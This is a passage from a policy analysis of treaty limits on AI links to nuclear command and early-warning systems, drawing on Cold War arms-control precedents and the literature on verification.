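The table applies four phrases from the national pledges, the General Assembly's resolution and the Rome Declaration. "Yes" would mean that, on a fair reading, the phrase requires a state to change the connection or give it up.

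| Connection | "decision to use" | "informing and executing" | "autonomously initiate" | "reckless integration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite filter | No | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Briefing model | No | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Sensor switcher | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Maintenance scheduler | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Missile defence | No | No | No | Probably not |

A promise of human control over the "decision to use" nuclear weapons affects none of the five, because in each case a human leader still makes that decision. The UN General Assembly's request that AI systems not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use doesn't affect them either, though it might cover slightly more in other cases. For example, software that automatically summoned the leader to an emergency conference would arguably initiate a decision without making it.

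The phrase "informing and executing" is better because it covers the information a leader receives. But the promise covers only "critical" actions, and states have not defined "critical". A government could describe the satellite filter as routine data cleaning and the sensor switcher as a conventional operation. It could also say that the briefing model complies because a human leader reads the briefing.

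France, the United Kingdom and the United States still support the phrase. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three, repeated it while explaining why they had not supported the Assembly's resolution. However, the United States included the phrase in the first version of its 2023 declaration on military AI and later removed it. Saltini, citing unnamed American officials, reports that some states without nuclear weapons feared the phrase would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

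"Reckless integration" is a difficult term to use in a treaty because recklessness usually depends on what someone knew. In many legal systems, people are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk. A government that never studied its satellite filter might then be in a better legal position than one that studied it, found a flaw and went ahead. The Rome Declaration gives the ban the purpose of maintaining "meaningful human control", so negotiators could define reckless integration as any connection that removes such control. But they would then have to define meaningful human control, a term Russia has already rejected.

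### An illustrative rule about the link

A treaty could instead describe the link between the AI and the nuclear system. The rule below illustrates this approach. Nobody appears to have proposed it, and its five-minute limit is arbitrary.

The rule would apply whenever the output of an AI system flows into a system that warns of nuclear attack, advises on nuclear use, or sends or carries out nuclear orders. It would not apply to an AI that only reads data from such a system. A link covered by the rule would be legal only if it met three conditions:

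1. A person must authorise any action that the output would trigger. Actions include discarding data and moving a sensor, as well as firing a weapon.
2. That person must have at least five minutes to decide.
3. Within that time, the person must be able to check the output through an independent channel, meaning one that does not use the same model, data or network.

| Connection | Output flows into a nuclear system? | Person authorises the action? | Time to intervene | Independent channel? | Result |
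|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite filter | Yes | No | None, for discarded data | Radar, but only later | Forbidden |
| Briefing model | Yes | Yes | Minutes to weeks | Only if staff prepare their own briefing | Depends |
| Sensor switcher | Yes | No | Seconds | Perhaps another radar | Forbidden |
| Maintenance scheduler | Yes | Yes | Days | Technicians can inspect the part | Legal |
| Missile defence | No | No | Seconds | Varies | Not covered |

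A state could change the forbidden links to comply with the treaty without removing the AI. The satellite filter could label signals as suspicious or harmless instead of discarding any. Officers could see the unfiltered data on a second screen and check another sensor for comparison, but they would then have more to review, which is the work the filter was meant to reduce. For the sensor switcher, an officer responsible for nuclear warning could decide whether to release the radar. Waiting for that decision would slow the air war, and commanders might lose a target.

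Because the rule examines each link separately, it could also exempt missile defence without exempting nuclear warning. The rule would not cover the model's message to the interceptor battery, but if the same message also went to the nuclear warning centre, that link would have to meet all three conditions. The United States might accept this more readily than a general limit on fast connections, since it already sets a lower standard for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. According to Su and colleagues, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while its nuclear policy requires a human in the loop.

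The rule about data links would not stop an enemy's radar from mistaking a rising interceptor for an attacking missile. It also forbids some useful actions. A program that defends a nuclear communications network against hackers may have to block an intruder within a fraction of a second, before anyone could approve the block. Negotiators could exempt actions that people can quickly reverse and that don't affect warnings or orders, but they would need to define those terms too.

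Five minutes may be too short, since American officers took about six minutes to check the 1979 alarm. A longer minimum would rule out more uses of AI. With a 15-minute minimum, a leader who planned to launch before incoming missiles landed could hardly use the briefing model at all. The leader could still decide faster without AI, because the rule limits only how a state uses the model's output. The rule is therefore less demanding than a guaranteed minimum decision time, but also less protective.

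Negotiators would still need to define AI, but the definition could be broad. A treaty that banned AI outright from nuclear command and defined it as "any system trained on data" would also ban the maintenance scheduler. Under the link rule, the scheduler would count as AI but would still be allowed because it has no forbidden connection. Extending the rule to all software would keep states from evading it by rewriting neural networks as fixed rules. It would also cover automation that has been part of warning systems since the Cold War, so states would probably demand time to adapt or an exemption for existing equipment.

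### When approval is only a formality

A human can approve an action without controlling it. Suppose an officer must press a button before a program can send a warning to the leader, and has approved all 1,000 warnings so far. The same record could come from a careful officer and an excellent program, or from an officer who never looks at the warnings.

Something like this has reportedly happened in conventional war. Saltini cites press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system said to identify suspected Hamas operatives, that describe staff serving only as a "rubber stamp" for its output. Nuclear officers would face far fewer decisions and much higher stakes, which should make them more careful. But they might also have less time, and no experience of a real attack to compare with what is on their screens.

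Saltini and Pan go too far when they conclude that promises to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also keep the risk of accidental launch below a numerical limit. A human can catch an error, as Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he rejected a false warning. But his success depended on his doubts about a new system, and a treaty cannot require officers to be sceptical.

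A treaty can require the conditions that make a human operator's scepticism useful. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists what states think an operator needs, including enough information about the weapon and the situation, room to exercise judgement, and the ability to change the mission or switch the system off. A nuclear version could add the authority to refuse without punishment. The time limit and independent channel in the illustrative rule also give the officer a fair chance to catch an error, though the officer could still let the five minutes pass without looking for one.

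States could also measure whether an officer's approval is a real check. In regular drills, trainers would feed officers false warnings and record how many they rejected. A treaty might require officers to reject nine out of ten, a standard that anyone who approved everything would fail. This would apply Saltini and Pan's idea to a part of the system that a state can test, and replace one of the guesses in their calculation with a measurement.

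It would be difficult to make the drills both safe and realistic. To avoid a repeat of the 1979 alarm, trainers would have to plant the errors on a separate system, where officers would know they are in a drill. Officers may reject a false warning there but believe the same warning during a war, when they already expect an attack. A good score would therefore be weak evidence of how officers would behave in a crisis, though a bad score would be strong evidence that their approval is a formality.

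### Keeping the text up to date

Definitions based on technique would become outdated fastest. Fifteen years ago, before deep learning became the standard approach to image recognition, few negotiators would have thought to mention neural networks. A list of functions would last longer, though new kinds of software, such as AI agents that work across several systems, would not fit neatly into it. Rules on timing, human approval and independent checks should need the fewest changes because they do not depend on how the software works.

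One way to force a revision is to give the treaty an end date. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years and could be extended by five, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". AI is likely to change a great deal in 15 years. A three-year term would keep the text closer to the technology, but the parties would risk losing the whole agreement if relations were bad when it came up for renewal.

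Negotiators could also split the treaty into main articles and a technical annex. The articles would contain the obligations and would be hard to change. The annex would hold the definitions, the list of systems and the number of minutes, and the parties could revise it more easily. They would need a body to propose revisions. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear command to a standing group of governmental experts, and to consider further limits there. Such a group could also review the annex every year or two.

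The voting rule would matter more than the timetable. Under consensus, one government can block any change. The UN talks on autonomous weapons work this way. According to the Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries, including Brazil, had proposed negotiating a rulebook, but in November 2026 the members agreed only to continue talking until 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Majority voting would be quicker, but no nuclear-armed state is likely to let other countries rewrite the rules for its command system.

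The Chemical Weapons Convention has a compromise for technical changes to its annexes. If its executive council recommends a change, the change takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. A member has to object openly, so it can't hold up a change by staying silent. For an agreement among two or three nuclear powers, this might be enough to keep routine corrections moving, but it would not help with a change that one of them opposed.

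Updating the annex will always take some time, so negotiators would also have to decide how to treat a new kind of connection before the annex mentions it. If the treaty allows everything the annex does not forbid, a state can install the connection immediately and will then have a reason to block any amendment against it. If the treaty forbids every AI link to nuclear command that the annex does not permit, a state that wants the connection has to persuade the others first. The second rule is safer, but it would delay improvements to early warning, and a government that expected to lead in AI would have little reason to sign.

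## What do earlier treaties show about limiting links between systems?

Between 1971 and 1994, Washington and Moscow made several agreements that limited what each side's nuclear systems could do together, or how that side operated them, not just how many weapons it could have. None mentions AI, but they show what kinds of limit another country can check. The other side could usually detect a violation that changed something physical, such as the site of a radar or the shape of an aircraft, but it had no way to detect one that changed only the contents of a computer's memory.

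### What a radar may do, and where it may stand

A defence against long-range missiles links radars that track incoming warheads, computers that predict their paths, and interceptors that fly up to meet them. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences to two small areas each, later reduced to one, so that each would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. Either country could have got round this limit by connecting other equipment to its defences. The commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* mentions the worry that engineers would improve anti-aircraft missiles and their radars until they could stop nuclear missiles too.

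Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving equipment outside the permitted defences the ability to counter strategic missiles, or from testing it "in an ABM mode". It also required any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country's own territory and face outward, where it could warn of an attack but would do little to help defend the interior. Article V banned automatic and semi-automatic equipment for quickly reloading interceptor launchers.

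The rule about roles led to disputes. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the two governments had to negotiate further statements to settle what counted as testing in an ABM mode. If an anti-aircraft radar is running while a test missile flies past, its owner can say it was watching for aircraft, and a satellite photograph cannot show otherwise. A radar's location and direction are much harder to dispute.

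Neither rule limited the data links between warning radars and nuclear command, so each side could couple the two as tightly as it liked. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that launch on warning requires "very tight integration" between them and almost automatic procedures. The Soviet Union also connected the missile-defence radars near Moscow to its early-warning network between 1973 and 1978, soon after signing the treaty. Article VI restricted giving a warning radar a missile-defence role but not the reverse, and a satellite would have had trouble detecting that connection anyway.

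### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Podvig writes that in September 1979 the Soviet government approved a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to cover a gap in its warning of missiles from the northeast. An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, after several years of construction. Cloud and long northern nights had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

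The radar stood about 750 km from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. American officials feared that it would direct interceptors as part of a nationwide defence. The Soviet government replied that it was for tracking objects in space. That purpose would have exempted it from the location rule, which covers only radars "for early warning".

Soviet officials were franker in private. In a December 1986 note, published online by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inland. Eleven months later, six senior figures, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, suggested pausing construction if the United States paused work on a radar it was building in Britain. Their memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, also published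 by the university, offered as a last resort to dismantle the equipment if both countries agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with a new radar in Greenland, outside American territory. The United States described that radar as a modernised version of an older one.

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that by 1988 the United States held that new arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union demolished the radar station. Moscow offered to change the station's use instead. It transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed putting an international staff in charge, according to the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). Washington insisted on demolition. Soviet forces could have quickly taken back a working radar, but building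 another would have taken them years.

Shevardnadze admitted in October 1989 that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he also implied the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar's purpose. Workers began dismantling the radar in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

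A month before his public admission, Shevardnadze had told the American secretary of state that the radar was for early warning and had been built inland for convenience and to save money. If that is true, the Americans had misjudged the radar's purpose but were right about the violation. They could make their case without proving that anyone planned a nationwide defence. The evidence also persuaded people with no wish to discredit arms control. According to Arms Control Wonk, Paul Warnke, who had been President Carter's chief arms negotiator, told Congress at least twice that the radar broke the treaty. Even so, the United States took six years to get an admission about a building it could photograph, and a dispute about software would start from much weaker evidence.

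Compliance also left the northeastern gap open. Podvig did not consider the gap a serious danger, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were poorly suited to a disarming first strike. Russia built a different radar at the same place long after the United States had left the treaty in 2002. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2017) reported that construction began in 2013 or 2014 and that the radar went on duty in December 2017. Those three or four years are a fair estimate of how long a state would need to reverse a limit of this kind. Limits on AI in early warning could likewise prevent one danger but leave a country with worse information about another.

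### Telling one aircraft, test or warhead from another

Unlike radars, aircraft move, and they can be switched to other roles. SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers to refuel other planes. Because these aircraft were a bomber type, the United States had reason to ask whether they could go back to carrying bombs.

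To distinguish bombers from similar aircraft, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979) required "functionally related observable differences". These are features that satellites and other remote sensors can see and that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a bomber's mission. Removing the bomb-bay doors and sealing the opening would be an example. The Soviet Union promised to alter all 31 tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty required less for some other distinctions. An existing heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from one that carried them. Changing an aircraft's appearance is easier than removing a capability, but it is weaker evidence of what the aircraft can do.

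SALT II also had a rule for differences that nobody could see. If a country had tested one launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as having such a missile, so the Americans did not need to look inside each Soviet silo. Under a similar rule for AI, once a state had connected a model to its nuclear warning system, every installation of that model would count as connected. That might work for software written only for warning centres, but it would be absurd for a general-purpose language model that thousands of government offices use.

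Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. One of its weaker provisions concerned telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Each side listened to the other's telemetry to learn what kind of missile it was testing. Under SALT II, a state could encrypt these signals unless this impeded verification. In practice, the state encrypting the signals was the first to judge whether it did, and the Soviet Union went on encoding its signals.

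The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) replaced that judgement with a list of rules. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, Article X required each side to broadcast all telemetry from its missile flight tests and banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and storing the data in capsules. The treaty's protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, also required the testing state to hand over recordings within 50 days. Each side could still hide the telemetry from up to 11 flight tests a year.

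A state could break the encryption rule at its next test by switching encryption on, but the other side would know at once because it couldn't read the signal. Of the precedents that can be checked, this rule comes closest to limiting what happens inside a machine, but it had an obvious gap. The testing state chose which measurements the missile made, so the other side could learn only what that state's engineers had decided to record. A warning computer would also be harder to monitor than a missile in flight, because it doesn't need to broadcast anything a foreign receiver could pick up.

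START also separated nuclear from non-nuclear forces. It barred heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons from sharing an air base with those equipped only for conventional ones, and it required bombers' nuclear weapons to stay at least 100 km from the conventional bombers' bases. A state that wanted to arm a conventional bomber with nuclear weapons would have had to move the weapons or the aircraft, giving the other side a chance to notice. This separation resembles a firebreak, but it applied only to aircraft and their weapons, so both kinds of bomber could still take orders through the same satellites.

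Satellites were no help with the problem that arose under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Soviet Union planned to use former bases of the banned SS-20 missile for the permitted SS-25, and each travelled in a sealed canister. An SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so the negotiators agreed to let inspectors measure neutrons outside the canister. The official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure:

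1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured missiles of each type at two Soviet bases. Its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. At later inspections, the two sides recorded the neutrons from each canister together and compared them with the benchmark.
3. If a reading differed by more than 50%, the hosts had to open the canister.
4. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have the hosts open it, whatever the readings.

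The inspectors needed to know only whether there was one warhead or three. Three similar warheads give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so a crude measurement, with a margin of 50%, was enough to catch a hidden SS-20 without revealing much else. A more precise instrument would have been less acceptable. DeVolpi (1989), in *Arms Control Treaty Verification*, explains that no state would accept a measurement that revealed the size or spacing of the parts of its warheads, so for some uses designers would have to make the instruments "deliberately coarse".

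### Targets in a computer's memory

The agreement that comes closest to a limit on software is a January 1994 declaration by Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin. They announced that their strategic missiles would have no targets by 30 May (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1994). The missiles, warheads and crews would stay where they were. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the computers on three of the four American missile types would contain no target data. The computers on the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference, so crews set them to points in the open ocean.

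Outside observers could not check where the missiles were aimed. A missile aimed at Moscow looks the same as one aimed at the Pacific, weighs the same and gives off the same neutrons. An inspector would have had to read the memory of the guidance computer, among the most secret parts of the weapon, and then trust that the display showed its real contents. Neither government offered that access. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* reported that outside observers had not been allowed to confirm the change.

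Even a perfect inspection would have been out of date almost immediately. The Federation of American Scientists says that crews could restore the targets in "seconds to minutes", so the target data must have remained readily available. After an inspector confirmed that a missile had no target, a state could have restored the target and launched the missile before the inspector left the base.

The pledge still had some value, because a detargeted missile launched by a fault would have been less likely to hit a city. This benefit did not require the two governments to trust each other, since each could reduce the danger from its own accidents by keeping its promise. The pledge did not protect against a deliberate attack, or against a rogue crew able to load a target.

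At a NATO ceremony in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at members of the alliance. His aides quickly corrected this to say that Russia would stop targeting those countries, the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reported. The promise Yeltsin inadvertently made was stronger than changing targets, which takes a few keystrokes, because removing warheads takes heavy equipment and time, and inspectors or neutron detectors can confirm it.

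A promise to switch off an AI link has the same weakness if the software stays installed, as does a promise to keep a setting that requires human approval. A state could slow its own return to the link by deleting the model, removing the computers and training officers to work without them. That would be a more serious commitment than detargeting, although a rival could not tell from outside whether the state had taken these steps.

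### A duty to organise safely

The oldest of these agreements, the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), is also the closest in subject. It came from a separate working group on accidental war that American and Soviet negotiators set up in 1971 during talks on limiting missiles, and it covers how nuclear forces are organised rather than the weapons themselves. In Article 1, each side promises to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary". This wording lets each state judge its own safeguards, so a government could connect an AI model to its warning system and still comply if it decided its safeguards were adequate.

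The duties to notify are more definite. Under Article 3, each side must tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. Sunlight that a model mistook for a missile would probably count as an unidentified object. An error like the one caused by a failed chip in 1980 fits less well, because the sensors had detected nothing and nobody had interfered. A short amendment could extend the article to faults inside a state's own warning computers, including AI errors, and Article 7 provides for talks on amendments.

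The agreement has no article on verification. Other states can observe compliance with only one of its main duties, which is to give advance notice of missile launches toward the other country. Satellites and radars would detect the missile, so a missing notice would be obvious. If a government did not report a false alarm, the other side might never learn of it. The agreement has no end date, perhaps partly because it requires so little that neither side has had much reason to leave.

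### Visible limits and lasting limits

The last column of this table combines recorded times, for the radar and the missile targets, with rough estimates.

| Agreement | What it limited | What the other side could observe | How fast a state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, roles | Giving other equipment a missile-defence role | Tests, though their purpose was disputable | Probably years, if the new role needed testing |
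| ABM Treaty, location | Where new warning radars stood and faced | The building and its antenna | Three years or more |
| SALT II | Bomber types used for other jobs | Changes to the airframe | Weeks or months in a workshop |
| START, test data | Hiding a missile's measurements | The radio signal and the recordings | At the next test, but openly |
| START, bombers | Basing nuclear and conventional bombers together | Aircraft and storage sites | Hours or days |
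| INF | Keeping SS-20s at bases converted for SS-25s | Neutrons, and one opened canister | Years to rebuild destroyed missiles |
| Detargeting, 1994 | Target data in missile computers | Nothing | Seconds to minutes |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Poor safeguards and silence about incidents | Missile launches without notice | At any time, mostly unseen |

A limit that could be reversed quickly was still useful if breaches were easy to see, as with the limits on encrypting test data. Limits that took a long time to reverse helped even when detection was late. The United States took years to find the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the radar was still unfinished when it was found. Detargeting could be reversed quickly, and a breach was hard to detect. Most limits on AI links would have the same two weaknesses unless negotiators tied them to something physical.

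For some AI links, states could create a visible feature to check if none already exists. Soviet tankers looked like bombers until negotiators required changes to them, and radar technology does not require a country to put its radars on the coast. If a treaty required an officer to carry warnings by hand between two unconnected machines, as some advocates of firebreaks propose, an inspector in the room could look for a cable. A satellite could not see one, and the inspector might miss a wireless connection or a second cable in the next building.

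Whether such a feature is possible depends on how the AI joins the systems. A shared network needs cables, radios or switches, so it leaves some physical trace. A model's commands to another machine may travel over a line that already carries ordinary radar data, and the line looks the same either way. A rule that gives an officer five minutes to decide exists only in software and procedures, much like a missile's target. A shared model is the hardest case, because two warning centres could replace their separate programs with copies of the same one without changing their buildings, cables or screens.

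## Why is a limit on AI connections hard to verify?

An inspector with full access to two warning centres could check whether both run the same AI model. But the inspector would also learn how each centre detects missiles and how an attacker might blind it. A nuclear-armed state is unlikely to give a rival that knowledge to prove that it is complying with a treaty.

### Enough to catch cheating, too little to help an attacker

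*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often keep inspectors out because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see weaknesses that their own government could exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation for why states so rarely limit their arms is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but that doesn't explain why states don't remove the fear by letting inspectors in.

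In their mathematical model, one state could secretly arm while another watches it. If the watching state's own satellites and spies are good enough to deter cheating, the two need no inspections. Otherwise they can reach an agreement only if:

monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ monitoring the inspected state can safely allow

An inspection plan can satisfy both states only if τ_min ≤ τ_max, where τ is the probability that the watching state detects cheating. τ_min is the lowest probability at which cheating stops being worthwhile. τ_max is the highest probability that inspections can provide before they reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

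The left side depends on how quickly cheating would work and how much the cheater would gain. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, cheating is not worthwhile when:

[p + τ(1 − p)] × R ≥ pG − c

Here p is the chance that cheating succeeds within a given period, R is the reward for compliance that the cheater would lose, G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and c is the cost of trying. The table uses invented values, with R = 10 and c = 1.

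| Chance of success per period (p) | Gain from success (G) | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 33% |
| 20% | 50 | 88% |
| 20% | 20 | 13% |

Monitoring must be much better if states can cheat faster, but it can be weaker if they would gain less by cheating. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

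In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, however quickly one of them could cheat. They could then accept near-perfect monitoring, so the other state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement. The speed of a software update therefore does not by itself rule out a treaty, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the monitoring needed to catch the update would expose too many other secrets.

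### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which guarded him and also hid weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

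The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is less certain, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have invaded even after a clean inspection.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused to accept them, partly because inspectors might have discovered that some of its military stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

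During the 1980s negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides reached a deal after narrowing the inspections.

Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of these arms races, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

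### Distinguishability and embeddedness

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare technologies by two properties.

Distinguishability here means how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, while many military drones look like commercial ones. When the difference is hard to see, the observing state needs more monitoring, which raises the left side of the inequality.

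Embeddedness is how widely a technology is spread through a state's forces and economy. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. An inspector who examines a widely embedded technology may also learn about many other systems that use it or are near it. The inspected state can therefore safely allow less inspection, which lowers the right side of the inequality.

Vaynman and Volpe call embeddedness "integration", a term that is easy to confuse with tight coupling. A language model that clerks throughout an army use to draft letters is widely embedded but only loosely coupled to anything dangerous. A custom program in one bunker that automatically puts bombers on alert is tightly coupled but hardly embedded. Tight coupling makes accidents more likely to spread, while embeddedness means that inspections reveal more about the military being inspected.

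Vaynman and Volpe tested their predictions on 24 military technologies. They counted a technology twice if its properties had changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Military use | Spread | Expected result | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Niche | Best prospects, with few obstacles to monitoring | 2, including long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
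| Hard to distinguish | Niche | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | 6, including nuclear technology | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but none on the other three |
| Easy to distinguish | Wide | Modest prospects, with little or restricted inspection | 16, including warships and aircraft | Agreements on many of them |
| Hard to distinguish | Wide | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" | 5, including drones and cyber weapons | One agreement, on biological weapons |

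Space technology is a useful test because it moved from the top row to the bottom row. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit had no provisions for verification. By the late 1970s, armed forces and companies both relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much.

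The record on missiles is harder to interpret. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because by then the missiles stood in underground silos and the rockets on open launch pads. Vaynman co-wrote both studies, and both explanations may be right. But because the agreement fits either explanation, we cannot tell from it precisely how much each factor matters.

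The biological weapons treaty is also an awkward case for Vaynman and Volpe. They count it as support for their framework because it has no effective verification, yet states signed it. Their framework seems better at predicting whether states will accept inspections than whether they will reach an agreement. They also deliberately left out politics. In her later book, Vaynman argues that upheavals such as a change of leader can make rivals more willing to limit their arms, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

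### What an inspector would have to see

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". However, none of their 29 cases is quite like an AI link in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out components and communications equipment.

Their definition of distinguishability also needs adjusting. A missile-warning centre is clearly military, so an inspector would instead have to tell a forbidden military use from a permitted one. Suppose a treaty allowed the satellite filter described earlier to label signals but not to discard them. A state could do either with the same model on the same server by changing only a setting, and the two uses would look identical from the outside.

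To check the setting, the inspector would have to examine the software while it was running. That would probably reveal how faint a signal must be for the system to ignore it, and an attacker could look for ways to stay below that level. The inspector might also learn how long officers take to confirm a warning and which backup they use when the main system fails. Saddam feared that inspections would help his enemies overthrow him, and a nuclear-armed state would similarly fear that inspections could help a rival destroy its ability to retaliate.

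States have sometimes avoided this problem by keeping inspectors away from military sites. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran included thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. States could not make that compromise in a treaty on NC3, because the forbidden link would be inside a military site.

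#### Breakout by software update

A state could also remove a forbidden link before an inspection and restore it afterwards. Breakout, the rapid move from compliance to a forbidden capability, might then take only minutes. Surprise inspections would help only if the inspectors could reach the computers before the operators removed the link. If the operators needed ten minutes and the inspectors spent an hour at the gate, the inspectors would miss the link even if they made a surprise visit every day.

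In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means p is close to 100%. The model may understate the problem, because it assumes that everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists. That assumption is reasonable for weapons, since a state gains bargaining power by revealing them. But a state that secretly restored an AI link would have little to gain from revealing it, so the cheating could continue unpunished.

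#### A model that passes inspection can still fail

Even with a complete copy of the model, inspectors could not predict its behaviour by reading its billions of numbers, so they would have to test it. If it passed all 3,000 test cases, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar cases. A real attack, or an enemy's attempt to deceive the model, might differ from the test cases.

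The model may also change after the test. Hickey points out that developers often continue to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) after putting it into service. Rivals may not know how it would behave after that training or in a different setting. Even an unchanged language model can answer the same crisis question differently from one run to the next, as happened in the simulations described earlier.

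A treaty can partly avoid the difficulty of judging whether a model is reliable by limiting what the model's output may do. Inspectors would then need to confirm that a person must approve each action, which is simpler than predicting how the model will behave in a war. They would still need access to the system, and the operators could change it later.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

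Better sensors and software could reveal more without anyone entering a secret site, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because the information that shows compliance may also be useful for other purposes. A complete record of a warning centre's software updates, for example, could help prove that the centre had not installed a forbidden link, but it would also show a rival how often the software had problems and how long repairs took.

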